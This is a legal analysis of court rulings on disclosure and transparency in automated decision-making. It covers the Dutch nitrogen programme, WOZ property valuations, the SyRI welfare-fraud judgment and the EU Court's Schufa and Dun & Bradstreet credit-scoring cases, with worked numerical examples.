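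The threshold of 0.05 mol showed why the duty was needed. According to the province, calculations put the combined deposition from all projects below the threshold at under 4 mol per hectare at 95% of the sites and at no more than 7 mol at the rest. Those amounts were not obviously harmless, because at the Groote Peel, one of the two bogs, the PAS had set aside only 5 mol for these projects and other growth that needed no new permission. But nobody had published the calculations. Because the files were so large and complex, the government side explained them orally at a meeting on 27 July 2016. Staff attended from the ministry, the national environmental institute RIVM and the foundation that gives Dutch administrative judges technical advice. The Werkgroep was not invited, and the slides did not contain the calculations. The judges held that neither they nor the Werkgroep could assess the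 threshold.

Other assumptions failed in the same way. The PAS was based on the assumption that deposition would keep falling, but the concentration of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000, although calculated emissions had. The province said it had allowed for this, but the documents did not show how. The Werkgroep also feared that farmers would move animals towards the Peel. The province answered that AERIUS took such moves into account, but the judges found no description of this in the factsheets.

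The foundation lost some points because it had not substantiated them. It argued that the assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year lacked a scientific basis, but gave no reason to think the figure was too low, and the judges accepted it as a high estimate. However, they faulted the ministers for claiming that the high figure provided a safety buffer without stating what growth they expected, so nobody could tell how big the buffer was.

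The court told the ministers what to fix in the PAS and thought the programme could probably continue, perhaps with less room for new projects. It refused to suspend the programme in the meantime. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal commentators had discussed the nature conservation questions at length and overlooked the disclosure duty.

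### How the objectors won

The Council of State issued another black-box ruling on 18 July 2018 (ECLI:NL:RVS:2018:2454), but the programme ended because of the Habitats Directive, not because of disclosure. In 2017 the court had asked the EU Court whether the directive allowed this kind of national assessment, and about 200 similar appeals had to wait for the answer. In November 2018 the EU Court held that an authority may count on the benefits of future measures only if those benefits are certain when it makes the assessment. On 29 May 2019 the Council of State concluded that the PAS did not meet this standard and could no longer support permits. Two months later, in *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3* (2019), it annulled the plan to widen the A27 and A12 motorways around Utrecht. Applicants continued to use AERIUS, but without the programme's thresholds and development space.

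The Werkgroep therefore owed its victory mainly to the directive. The two arguments support each other, because an authority that cannot show how large its safety margins are will struggle to show that a site is safe. A homeowner who disputes a tax valuation has no such rule to rely on and so depends more on the disclosure duty.

### The parsonage and the land-price scale

Dutch municipalities value every home each year under the Valuation of Immovable Property Act, known as the WOZ Act, and base local taxes on the result. They use computer models that compare each home with others that have sold. Traditional models split a sale price into land, outbuildings and the house. For the land, an appraiser draws up a table called the land-price scale (*grondstaffel*), in which the price per square metre declines as the plot gets larger.

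Suppose a house of 120 square metres on a 500-square-metre plot sold for 400,000 euros. If the scale values the first 300 square metres of land at 400 euros each and the rest at 200, the land is worth 160,000 euros. That leaves 240,000 for the house, or 2,000 per square metre. At those rates, a house of 150 square metres on a plot of 300 is valued at 420,000 euros. If the scale valued all land at 200 euros per square metre, the same sale would give a valuation of 435,000. The owner of the second house can look up the sale price, but cannot check how the valuation was calculated from it without the scale.

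The owner of a parsonage asked for the scale while objecting to the municipality's valuation. The municipality produced it only when the case reached the court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch. It argued that its software had not made the scale available earlier, and that the WOZ Act's rule on access to valuation data took precedence over the general duty to show an objector the documents in the case. Both lower courts found that the value was not too high, but ordered the municipality to pay costs because it had withheld the scale. The appeal judges added that this case showed that an owner could not blindly trust the tax official to apply the scale.

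The Supreme Court agreed on 17 August 2018 (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316). In the key passage, which *Van black box naar glass box* reproduces, the court held that a public body need not hand over documents that it cannot consult itself. But if a decision is wholly or partly the result of an automated process, the person concerned may want to check the choices, data and assumptions behind it and, if necessary, dispute them with reasons. The public body must then make sure that these can be inspected and verified, because otherwise the parties may end up in an unequal position. A municipality can therefore no longer justify a property value by saying that the model produced it. The Supreme Court took most of this wording from the Council of State, and lawyers call the case the black-box judgment.

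In May 2018 the Supreme Court held that electronic data can be case documents, but that software, including its source code, normally is not, because the program itself contains no information about the case. Dutch homeowners therefore get the tables and figures but usually not the program.

### Why opacity counts against the authority

Both Dutch courts reasoned that a person who appeals a decision has to explain what is wrong with it, and cannot do so if the origin of a figure is hidden. The public body chose the software and is better placed to obtain the information, so it must disclose how the figure was produced. This applies equality of arms before the hearing begins. It also helps the judge, who would otherwise have only one party's word for the figure. Neither court held that opaque software is unlawful in itself.

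The two courts imposed disclosure duties of different strength. The ministers had to publish without waiting for a request, because a nature group receives no letter when a farm gets a permit and may not know what to ask for. The Supreme Court's rule applies when an owner wants to check the valuation, so an owner who never asks may never learn that a land-price scale exists.

A municipality that fails to explain a valuation can still keep it. In the parsonage case, the municipality had to pay costs but its valuation stood. Lower courts have often ruled the same way when a municipality produced the missing data late and the value turned out to be sound. The outcome is different when the unexplained figure works against the owner. In a case before the district court of Gelderland on 7 December 2021, the valuer had raised sale prices by 8.29% to bring them up to date, while the Statistics Netherlands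 index showed 6.9%. The valuer could not explain the difference, and the owner won. On the same day another owner lost, even though the municipality had also used an unexplained high index, because that index worked in the owner's favour. A high index raises the adjusted price of a house sold before the valuation date and lowers that of a house sold after it.

Several courts have also rejected objections that state only that the municipality cannot prove its valuation. They expect the owner to explain why the valuation is wrong, which is fair only if the municipality has first shown how it arrived at the figure.

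The government thought the rulings sufficient. In a 2018 reply to parliamentary questions, it agreed with the researcher Marlies van Eck that new legislation would add little, because public bodies already had to justify the choices, data and assumptions behind a computer decision (Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, 2018). Such decisions were common. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), an article in a Dutch law journal, mentions AERIUS, automatic traffic fines based on number plates, and SyRI, the system for detecting welfare fraud.

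### Cost, suppliers and other people's homes

Municipalities first objected that disclosure was too much work. The court in 's-Hertogenbosch held in the parsonage case that a municipality must organise its records so it can retrieve the building blocks of a valuation efficiently, and repeated this against Eindhoven in 2022. The court of appeal for Arnhem-Leeuwarden likewise considered it the municipality's own organisational choice to use a system that could not send the data at the press of a button.

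Courts agreed less on how much municipalities had to explain, especially about the percentages used to update old sale prices. In January 2022 one district court required a municipality to hand over a spreadsheet of about 20,000 properties, although nobody could calculate the percentages directly from it. In March the Rotterdam court rejected a scatter plot and demanded the selection criteria and the address, type of home, date, price and official value for each sale. It still accepted the percentage because house prices were rising and it saw nothing irregular. Later that month the court in The Hague accepted a scatter plot. The Erasmus report calls the result a "black box paradox" because a municipality that hands over everything may leave the owner as confused as before. A tax office with an interest in disclosing less commissioned the report, but 20,000 rows without an explanation would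 indeed help few owners.

Disclosure has proved harder to obtain when a municipality uses third-party software. In February 2020 the Amsterdam court of appeal heard that the municipality of Castricum had no access to the data from which its system had calculated a property value. The court held that the municipality did not have to provide the data and left the decision in place. In July 2022 the Arnhem-Leeuwarden court also accepted that a municipality need not supply information it does not have. Both rulings rely on the Supreme Court's remark about documents that a public body cannot consult, and give too little weight to the sentence that follows it. If a lack of access were a sufficient excuse, a municipality could escape the duty to disclose by signing a contract that leaves the data with the supplier. Italy's Council of State ruled out that excuse in 2019, and the EU Court has since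 ruled on trade secrets under the GDPR.

The remaining objection was privacy, since every valuation relies on data about other people's homes. The WOZ Act gives the underlying data only to the person who received the valuation. In January 2022 a municipality warned of "catastrophic" consequences and trouble with the land registry if it released the sale prices behind its index. The district court of Oost-Brabant found no support for this and refused to keep the prices secret. But an owner cannot demand to know how the municipality arrived at the official values of the comparison homes. The Amsterdam court of appeal considered this irrelevant to the owner's own value, and the Supreme Court upheld its ruling in October 2022. Owners can therefore show that their own value is too high, but it is difficult for them to show that the model gave their neighbours more favourable values.

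Courts of appeal also disagreed about whether municipalities had to send owners the data or could just let them inspect it. The Supreme Court decided in August 2023 that owners who ask are entitled to a copy of the data behind the valuation, which can go beyond the standard valuation report. A few months later, an advocate general, who advises the Supreme Court, considered the national guides that municipalities use for valuations. In the Procureur-Generaal bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), he advised the court to overturn a ruling that had treated an owner as accepting the guides' residual values as accurate.

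Many objections come from firms that charge the owner nothing and earn their money from the costs awards that municipalities pay. Such a firm could profit from a missing table even when the valuation was correct. Parliament responded with a law that cut these awards. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the lower rate for the objection stage, and the government abolished it from 1 January 2025, according to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025). Lower awards discourage opportunistic claims, but they also weaken the duty to disclose, because a costs order is often the only penalty for breaking it.

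Municipalities have meanwhile begun to publish more without being asked. The Hague has a public document on its valuations that covers the property data it uses, including the land-price scale (Gemeente Den Haag, 2025). New rules in the government gazette modernise the valuation report for homes and are meant to make it easy for owners to contact the municipality early and correct errors in the recorded features of their home (Staatscourant, 2025).

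## The Netherlands: the SyRI welfare fraud system

Unlike the objectors in the nitrogen and property cases, people whom the Dutch government checked with Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) usually had no decision to appeal against or figure to dispute. SyRI compared records from several agencies and picked out people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes, and officials did not have to tell them. Civil rights groups therefore sued the state over the legislation behind the system. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English version of the Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, three judges who had never seen the model declared the rules on SyRI not binding.

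### From a request to a risk report

Dutch agencies were matching files long before SyRI had a legal basis. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their declared living situations. After the data protection authority criticised this, government investigators moved such matching into a closed environment known as the "black box", where they developed risk profiles until 2010.

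According to Çapkurt and Schuurmans's *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter* (2021), parliament passed the act behind SyRI in 2013 without debate. A decree set out the details in 2014, and the data protection authority and the advisory division of the Council of State both objected to how much data it covered. The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, replied that the list of data was exhaustive and that agencies had to check before each project whether they needed the data.

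A SyRI project started when at least two agencies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run the system for them. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the social affairs inspectorate and the benefit agencies UWV and SVB could make such a request. They had to state their aim, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted. A national steering group advised the minister, who announced the project in the government gazette.

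The decree listed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, education grants, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, civic integration duties and whether a person had health insurance. The agencies sent their files to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, stored the key in a separate file, and ran the coded records against the risk model.

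During the case the state explained roughly how the model worked. It gave points for each indicator, with more points for facts that occurred less often, and a record whose total reached a preset cut-off became a potential hit. The government gave undeclared bank accounts and multiple cars as examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cut-off is 10. A man on social assistance gets 7 points for a bank account that the tax administration knows about but the municipality does not, and 4 points for registering several cars in a short time. His total of 11 makes him a potential hit. Rare facts are not necessarily suspicious, however, and nobody outside the government could check how well the points indicated fraud.

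The foundation then restored the identities behind the hits and passed the records to the ministry. Analysts at the inspectorate looked for innocent explanations and decided which cases deserved investigation. For those, the minister sent the agencies risk reports, which police and prosecutors could also get if they asked and needed them for their work. The ministry kept each report in a register for up to two years. People could ask whether the register had a report about them, but officials did not have to notify them of a report or tell them that SyRI had processed their data. If the analysts made no report, they had to destroy the person's data within four weeks. The agencies reported back what their investigations found, and the analysts could use this to adjust the model.

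A risk report was not an administrative decision, so only a sanction that followed an investigation gave the person something to appeal against.

### Neighbourhoods and results

Between 2008 and 2014, Dutch intervention teams ran 160 anti-fraud projects and used SyRI or a precursor in 22 of them. Nearly all of these targeted particular neighbourhoods. Once SyRI had its legal basis, the government launched only five SyRI projects, one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem, and two in Rotterdam. At the hearing, the state confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

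Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018) announced that the data of all households in these two neighbourhoods would go into the system from 25 June 2018. The city abandoned the trial a year later, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

Privacy-Web's *SyRI algoritme dat burgers aanmerkt als hoog frauderisico* cites a finding by the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not yet detected a single case of fraud. It also wrongly attributes to SyRI the best-known figure about the system, that 62 of 113 high-risk reports in Capelle were false alarms. The state secretary, Tamara van Ark, explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2018) that the agencies had investigated those 113 files in a separate partnership, without SyRI. SyRI itself had produced 137 risk reports in Capelle,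 which led to 41 addresses.

None of these appears to have led to an investigation. In December 2019 Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer that the matching had not worked properly because the agencies had filled in some data fields incorrectly. A draft of the project report gave another reason, that most of the signals contained information the agencies already had, such as an account held by an administrator who managed a person's money. The final version left out this passage, and Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer in February 2020 that she could not find out why. She had already conceded that the foundation had destroyed the files from Eindhoven and Capelle almost 18 months late.

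### The claimants and the secret model

The claimants sued the state in March 2018. They were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), two privacy organisations, a body representing psychotherapists and their patients, the national council of benefit clients, and two authors. The trade union federation FNV joined them. They argued that SyRI was a dragnet that sorted citizens into risk profiles using data mining and deep learning, a technique for training self-learning systems. The state answered that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree.

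Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants with a brief to the court, which researchers at the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice helped to prepare. According to the center's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), he became involved because the government used SyRI exclusively to detect welfare fraud and similar irregularities. He argued that the system threatened the rights of the poorest in particular and appeared to discriminate against people with little money or a minority background.

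The state refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators and the data used in particular projects. Van Ark had told parliament that publication would reveal the government's methods and let potential offenders adjust their behaviour. This concern is reasonable for the indicators, since someone who knows that a fast-growing bank balance earns points can spread the money over several accounts. The concern explains less well why the state also gave the judges no verifiable information about how the model worked.

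### Reviewing legislation in the abstract

The judges declared the two authors' claims inadmissible because they had not shown any concrete connection between their own lives and SyRI. Few people could have shown one, since the government did not tell people when it processed their data. The organisations' claims were admissible because Dutch civil law lets an interest group sue on behalf of the people or values it represents. The exception was the benefit clients' council, which had no legal personality.

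With no individual file to examine, the judges reviewed in the abstract what the legislation allowed the government to do to anybody. This also helped them decide the case without knowing how SyRI worked. Because the state had withheld the model, they could not assess the claim about a simple decision tree. They accepted for the sake of the case that SyRI did not then use deep learning or data mining. But the decree's definition of a risk model did not exclude such techniques, and the government could develop new models later, so the safeguards had to be adequate for those too.

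The judges gave the legislature some leeway, but they fully reviewed the legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Legal basis, aim and fair balance

The judges did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was accessible and foreseeable enough to serve as a legal basis. The European Court of Human Rights had left the same question open about UK law in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police storage of fingerprints and DNA profiles, because its objections to the safeguards were enough to decide the case.

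The judges sided with the state on SyRI's aim. They agreed that social security depends on public support, that fraud undermines it, and that the government should use new technology to fight fraud. They took figures of 153 million euros in social security fraud and between 500 million and 1 billion euros in welfare fraud as evidence of a pressing social need. The claimants objected that SyRI had caught nobody, but the judges did not require proof in advance that it worked. This was generous to the state, because it is hard to call a measure necessary if it catches nobody.

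The remaining question was proportionality, in particular whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The judges took from *S. and Marper* the idea that a state using new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. They assessed the balance against three GDPR principles: transparency, purpose limitation (collecting data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than those purposes require).

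On transparency, the legislation did not specify which facts could point to an increased risk, what type of algorithm the model used or how the analysts worked. The judges therefore found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. People without a report also could not check whether the government had processed their data properly. SyRI could make biased links, for example based on low income or an immigration background, and without seeing the model nobody could tell whether the safeguards prevented this. The analysts' manual check did not solve the problem because their method was secret as well.

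The judges also objected on the grounds of purpose limitation and data minimisation. They considered the purposes specific enough, but found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process. Each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined files beforehand. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy impact of the legislation before the GDPR applied, but could not explain why it had not assessed each of the five projects.

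The judges therefore declared the provisions on SyRI not binding on the four organisations whose claims were admissible and the people they represent. Since Privacy First represents all Dutch citizens, the ruling applied generally. The state also had to pay 3,250.51 euros in costs.

The Hague court's use of Article 8 to require transparency was unusual. Çapkurt and Schuurmans point out that the European Court of Human Rights rarely relies on EU law and takes its data protection principles from a 1981 treaty that does not include transparency. The Hague judges read the principle into Article 8, partly because both parties had treated it as part of that article. Çapkurt and Schuurmans welcome the added protection, but another court might not follow a first-instance ruling that rests partly on a point the parties did not dispute.

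### What the court left undecided

The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, made without meaningful human involvement. The judges agreed that a report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no legal effect, because agencies could use it and the ministry could store it for two years. They did not decide whether a report met the rest of the definition of an automated decision, since the legislation violated Article 8 anyway. They also left open whether it breached other specific GDPR provisions or the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

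The judges found that SyRI might discriminate, but not that it had discriminated against anyone. They refused to order the state to disclose the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle, because the claimants could pursue that in the administrative courts. They also rejected as too general the demand that the state destroy all the data it had collected. The claimants stopped the system without learning how it had worked, and the people it had reported got no explanation from the case.

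### Whether a better system could pass

The ruling leaves room for risk models and some secrecy. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8, and they distinguished SyRI from older cases in which Dutch courts had accepted the matching of a limited set of data on objective criteria. The legislation failed because it provided no insight into the model and no "further legal safeguards to compensate" for that. A government could therefore try to keep the indicators secret and have an independent body test them. This would protect people against a bad model, but the subject of a risk report would still not know what to dispute.

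Publishing the SyRI model might not have been enough to make the system lawful. The government would still have linked 17 categories of data without an independent check, which the judges treated as a separate breach. But they also considered all the circumstances together, so they might have ruled differently if the model had been public.

Based on the judgment, Çapkurt and Schuurmans advise public bodies to start with a modest set of data, document their choices and assumptions, test the results and tell people that their data has been processed. For simple tasks they prefer decision trees, because errors in them are easier to find, but they would allow deep learning if auditors can examine it.

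The approach used in the SyRI case works only where there is legislation to challenge. Çapkurt and Schuurmans compare SyRI, which was set out in a statute, with the FSV, a list of fraud signals that the Dutch tax administration kept in secret and without a statute. More than 5,000 employees had access to the list, and a fraud label could lead the administration to stop a family's benefits or refuse it a payment plan. The list came to light only after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

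### Privacy, equality and poverty

Some commentators would have framed the case differently. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case* notes that the case also concerned the right to social security and the stigmatisation of people on benefits. The government scanned whole neighbourhoods because poor people lived there, while residents of wealthy suburbs did not risk being scanned. An analysis centred on personal data misses some of this, because much the same objections would apply if the government had scanned every household in the country.

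Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), however, welcomes the ruling as confirming that people who need social security have rights and are not suspects to be watched constantly. The judges also considered equality, treating protection against discrimination and stigmatisation as part of private life. The claimants could hardly have proved discrimination by a model they had never seen, but they did not have to, because the court ruled that the secrecy itself upset the balance.

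The reply works for SyRI but less well for a successor that publishes its criteria and limits its data but is still used only in poor districts. The judges said that targeting such districts is not always disproportionate, so opponents would have to rely on equality law, as opponents of the scoring of French benefit recipients did. Dutch equality law is weak here because the General Equal Treatment Act does not yet cover most typical government acts, such as levying taxes. The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) acknowledged this in a March 2026 note and proposed extending the act to all government acts of this kind.

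### After the judgment

The state did not appeal. In a letter dated 23 April 2020 (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*), Van Ark gave as one reason that SyRI had not proved effective. No SyRI projects were running at the time. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards. Meanwhile, ordinary risk-based supervision would continue, which was possible because the judges had upheld the general provision on data sharing between agencies. The partnership that selected the 113 files in Capelle had also relied on that provision.

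A month later the claimants wrote to the cabinet about a bill on data processing by partnerships (the WGS). Its text changed considerably after criticism from the data protection authority and others. It became law in June 2024 and took effect on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering and people with complex care and safety problems. The act differs from SyRI in mainly targeting criminals rather than benefit claimants. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that people receive a notice when the organisations exchange their data, which the SyRI legislation did not require. The FNV and the benefit clients' council nevertheless feared that the act would lead to new benefits scandals.

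Most risk selection by Dutch agencies falls outside that act. In October 2024 the data protection authority advised that an agency needs no specific legislation if it uses software only to choose which files an official will examine. It set five conditions: the agency must test for discrimination beforehand, it must repeat the test periodically, legal effects may follow only after meaningful human involvement, the selection may have no other significant effects, and people must be able to know about the selection if a decision follows. SyRI would have failed at least the condition on other significant effects, because the Hague judges found that its risk reports significantly affected people's private lives.

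Çapkurt objected that the authority had overlooked Article 8's requirement of a legal basis. In July 2025 the government agreed with her on the principle, but told the Tweede Kamer that the statute that gives an agency its task also provides the basis for processing the data. This may be enough for a simple check on a few facts, but for anything broader it is hard to reconcile with the SyRI judgment, in which the court found that even detailed legislation with limits on storage and access offered too little protection.

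Practice also falls short of the conditions. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter of 12 June, summarises a study of public service providers. The providers reported that an official always examined the selected files and that they did not store or share the selections. But regular testing for bias was not yet standard, and their decisions did not mention that software had selected the file. In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann propose to make testing of risk-profiling algorithms compulsory. This would address the bias, but people who do not know that software selected their file would still have no reason to ask how it did so.

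## The EU Court on credit scores: Schufa and Dun and Bradstreet

The Hague judges in the SyRI case left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, the EU Court (CJEU) ruled on a similar question about a German credit score. In February 2025, it ruled on how far a company must explain an Austrian one. Private companies calculated both scores, but Articles 15 and 22 apply equally to a benefits office.

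Both claimants sued a public authority. One sued the state of Hesse because its data protection commissioner would not act against the credit agency. The other sued the city of Vienna because it would not enforce a judgment she had won.

### A refused loan

Schufa, a German company, tells businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they have. The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman the Court calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after Schufa supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

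Schufa sent OQ her score and a broad outline of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers, not Schufa, made the decisions. Her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If that figure is the chance that she repays, about 14 in every 100 people like her do not, which is a high rate for a lender. OQ could learn little from the score without knowing the lender's cut-off.

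The claimant complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, and he rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged his decision in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred two questions to the EU Court. The first was whether calculating a score is already an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The second was whether, if it is not, Germany could impose its own conditions on scoring.

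Schufa tried to end the case early by arguing that a court may check only whether the commissioner handled a complaint properly, not whether his decision was right. The EU Court disagreed, citing its ruling of the same day that such decisions are subject to full judicial review. This helps anyone in a dispute with a public body over personal data, because they can complain to the data protection authority and then have a judge review the substance of its decision.

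### Why the score was the decision

Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges relied on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, where a decision "may include a measure" and the automatic refusal of an online credit application is an example. They concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that Schufa's software produced the score automatically.

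The remaining question was how the score affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The score therefore played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant, even though the bank issued the refusal. The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party draws strongly to establish, carry out or end a contract.

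The Court also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation for a decision. Schufa could lawfully refuse to explain the score's logic to OQ because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not know how Schufa calculates its scores. The calculation would also escape the limits in Article 22, even though it had largely determined the outcome. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and read the article broadly to close it.

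The result differs from ordinary administrative law, in which a person usually cannot challenge a preparatory step on its own. Under Article 22, a person can now have rights against an agency before it has issued anything she could appeal.

The Schufa ruling also weakens the defence that a human signed the decision. The judges examined the automated step and then asked how much weight the next organisation gave it. The score still counts as an automated decision if a clerk approves almost every result, but not if the clerk often departs from it, because the organisation then no longer draws strongly on the score.

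The Court read the "right" in Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An authority therefore cannot defend an unlawful automated decision by arguing that the claimant did not object in time.

### A test that depends on how people use the score

Genicot welcomes the result but doubts that the test is workable, because it depends on a factual finding about what banks do. The same score may count as a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if another bank weighs it with other facts. A credit agency must tell people about automated decisions when it processes their data, before it knows how the bank, employer or insurer that buys the score will use it.

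Suppose two towns lend poor tenants the deposit for a flat and buy the same credit score to assess applicants. Officials refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score in the first town and 55 of every 100 in the second. Under the *Schufa* test, the score is a decision in the first town and probably not in the second, although the company used the same data and formula. An applicant has only her own letter, so she cannot tell whether her score counts as a decision.

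The refusal rate can also mislead. In a third town, officials might spend an hour on each file, read the bank statements and still refuse 97 of the 100. The score may be good at predicting what a careful official would conclude. A judge would need to know what the officials looked at, whether they had the score in front of them when they started, and what happened in the three cases where they disagreed with it.

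The Court gave little guidance on how heavily the third party must rely on the score. It used "strongly", "determining role" and "almost all cases" without saying whether they mean the same thing. Advocate General Pikamäe had proposed narrower wording that required the third party to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes him. The judges left those words out of their answer. A claimant might therefore succeed by showing that the official relied on the score in her case, whatever the office usually does.

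Genicot proposes treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the United States, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies, regardless of how their customers use the scores, to disclose them for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them. Genicot's rule would be simpler, but it would also prohibit scores that hardly influence anyone unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applied.

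His objection is weaker for public bodies. A private agency sells scores to customers it does not control, whereas an agency that scores households for a municipality usually knows what the municipality does with the results. The authorities also hold the figures on how often officials depart from the score. The GDPR requires them to be able to show that they comply, so a claimant can reasonably ask a court to make them produce those figures.

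### What a statute must contain

Public bodies mostly rely on Article 22(2)(b), which leaves the safeguards to the statute that authorises the automated decision. Although the article does not say so, the CJEU held that such a statute must provide at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. It took these rights from recital 71, which does not distinguish between the exceptions in Article 22(2).

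The statute must also require the organisation to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data, secure the data, and prevent discriminatory effects. A clause providing only that an office "may decide by automated means" is not enough.

The processing must also comply with the general principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, such as data minimisation, and have a legal basis under Article 6. Member states may add detailed rules where the processing serves a legal obligation or a public task, but not where it rests on consent, a contract or a company's legitimate interests. Parliaments therefore have more room to write rules for a benefits office than for Schufa.

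The German rule in this case, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, allows the use of a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method, and it forbids scores based on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was a sufficient legal basis, because the section regulates how businesses use a score and not how an agency calculates it. The EU Court left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that Schufa would automatically breach the prohibition if the section was incompatible with EU law. A welfare statute could have the same defect if it lets officials consider a risk score but has no provision on the agency that produces it.

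### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman whom the Court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough.

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK went years without an adequate explanation of her credit score, although she was entitled to one. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company sued, relying on trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not allow her to understand her score.

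That judgment became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new since the judgment. She then sued the city.

The Vienna administrative court did not know what to order the company to disclose, so it appointed an expert. He said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that she had very good credit, while the operator had learned that her credit was not good enough for a payment of 10 euros a month.

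### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges found that the word used for "meaningful" means useful in the Dutch version, relevant in the Romanian and significant in the Spanish, and they treated these meanings as complementary. They also reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their rights to comment on an automated decision and to contest it without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the organisation "actually applied".

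Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible. Few people could find the reason for a refusal in such a formula or account. An organisation with a complicated model must still give an explanation, even though this takes more work. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how. For profiling, the judges suggested that a court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

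An invented example shows why this can be more useful than the formula. A credit agency starts everyone at 40 points. It adds 2 points for each year at the current address, up to ten years, and 20 for a permanent job. It subtracts 15 for each unpaid bill on record. The phone operator refuses anyone below 60. Vera has lived at her address for three years and has a permanent job and one unpaid bill on record.

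| Vera's data | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 40 + 6 + 20 − 15 | 51 | refused |
| Without the unpaid bill | 40 + 6 + 20 | 66 | accepted |
| With eight years at her address | 40 + 16 + 20 − 15 | 61 | accepted |

The agency can tell Vera in two sentences that she would have got the contract without the unpaid bill, or if she had lived at her address for eight years. If the bill belongs to someone else, she knows which entry to have corrected. If it is hers, she can still object that counting years at an address disadvantages people who recently moved to the country. She could have worked out what would have changed the decision from a formula with only three factors, but not from one with two hundred factors that affect one another.

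Counterfactual explanations have weaknesses too. The agency chooses which ones to give, so if it mentions only the address, Vera may never find out about the bill unless she also asks for a copy of her data. She cannot check whether the explanation is true unless someone runs the model again. She also cannot learn from the explanation whether the operator may lawfully use such a score.

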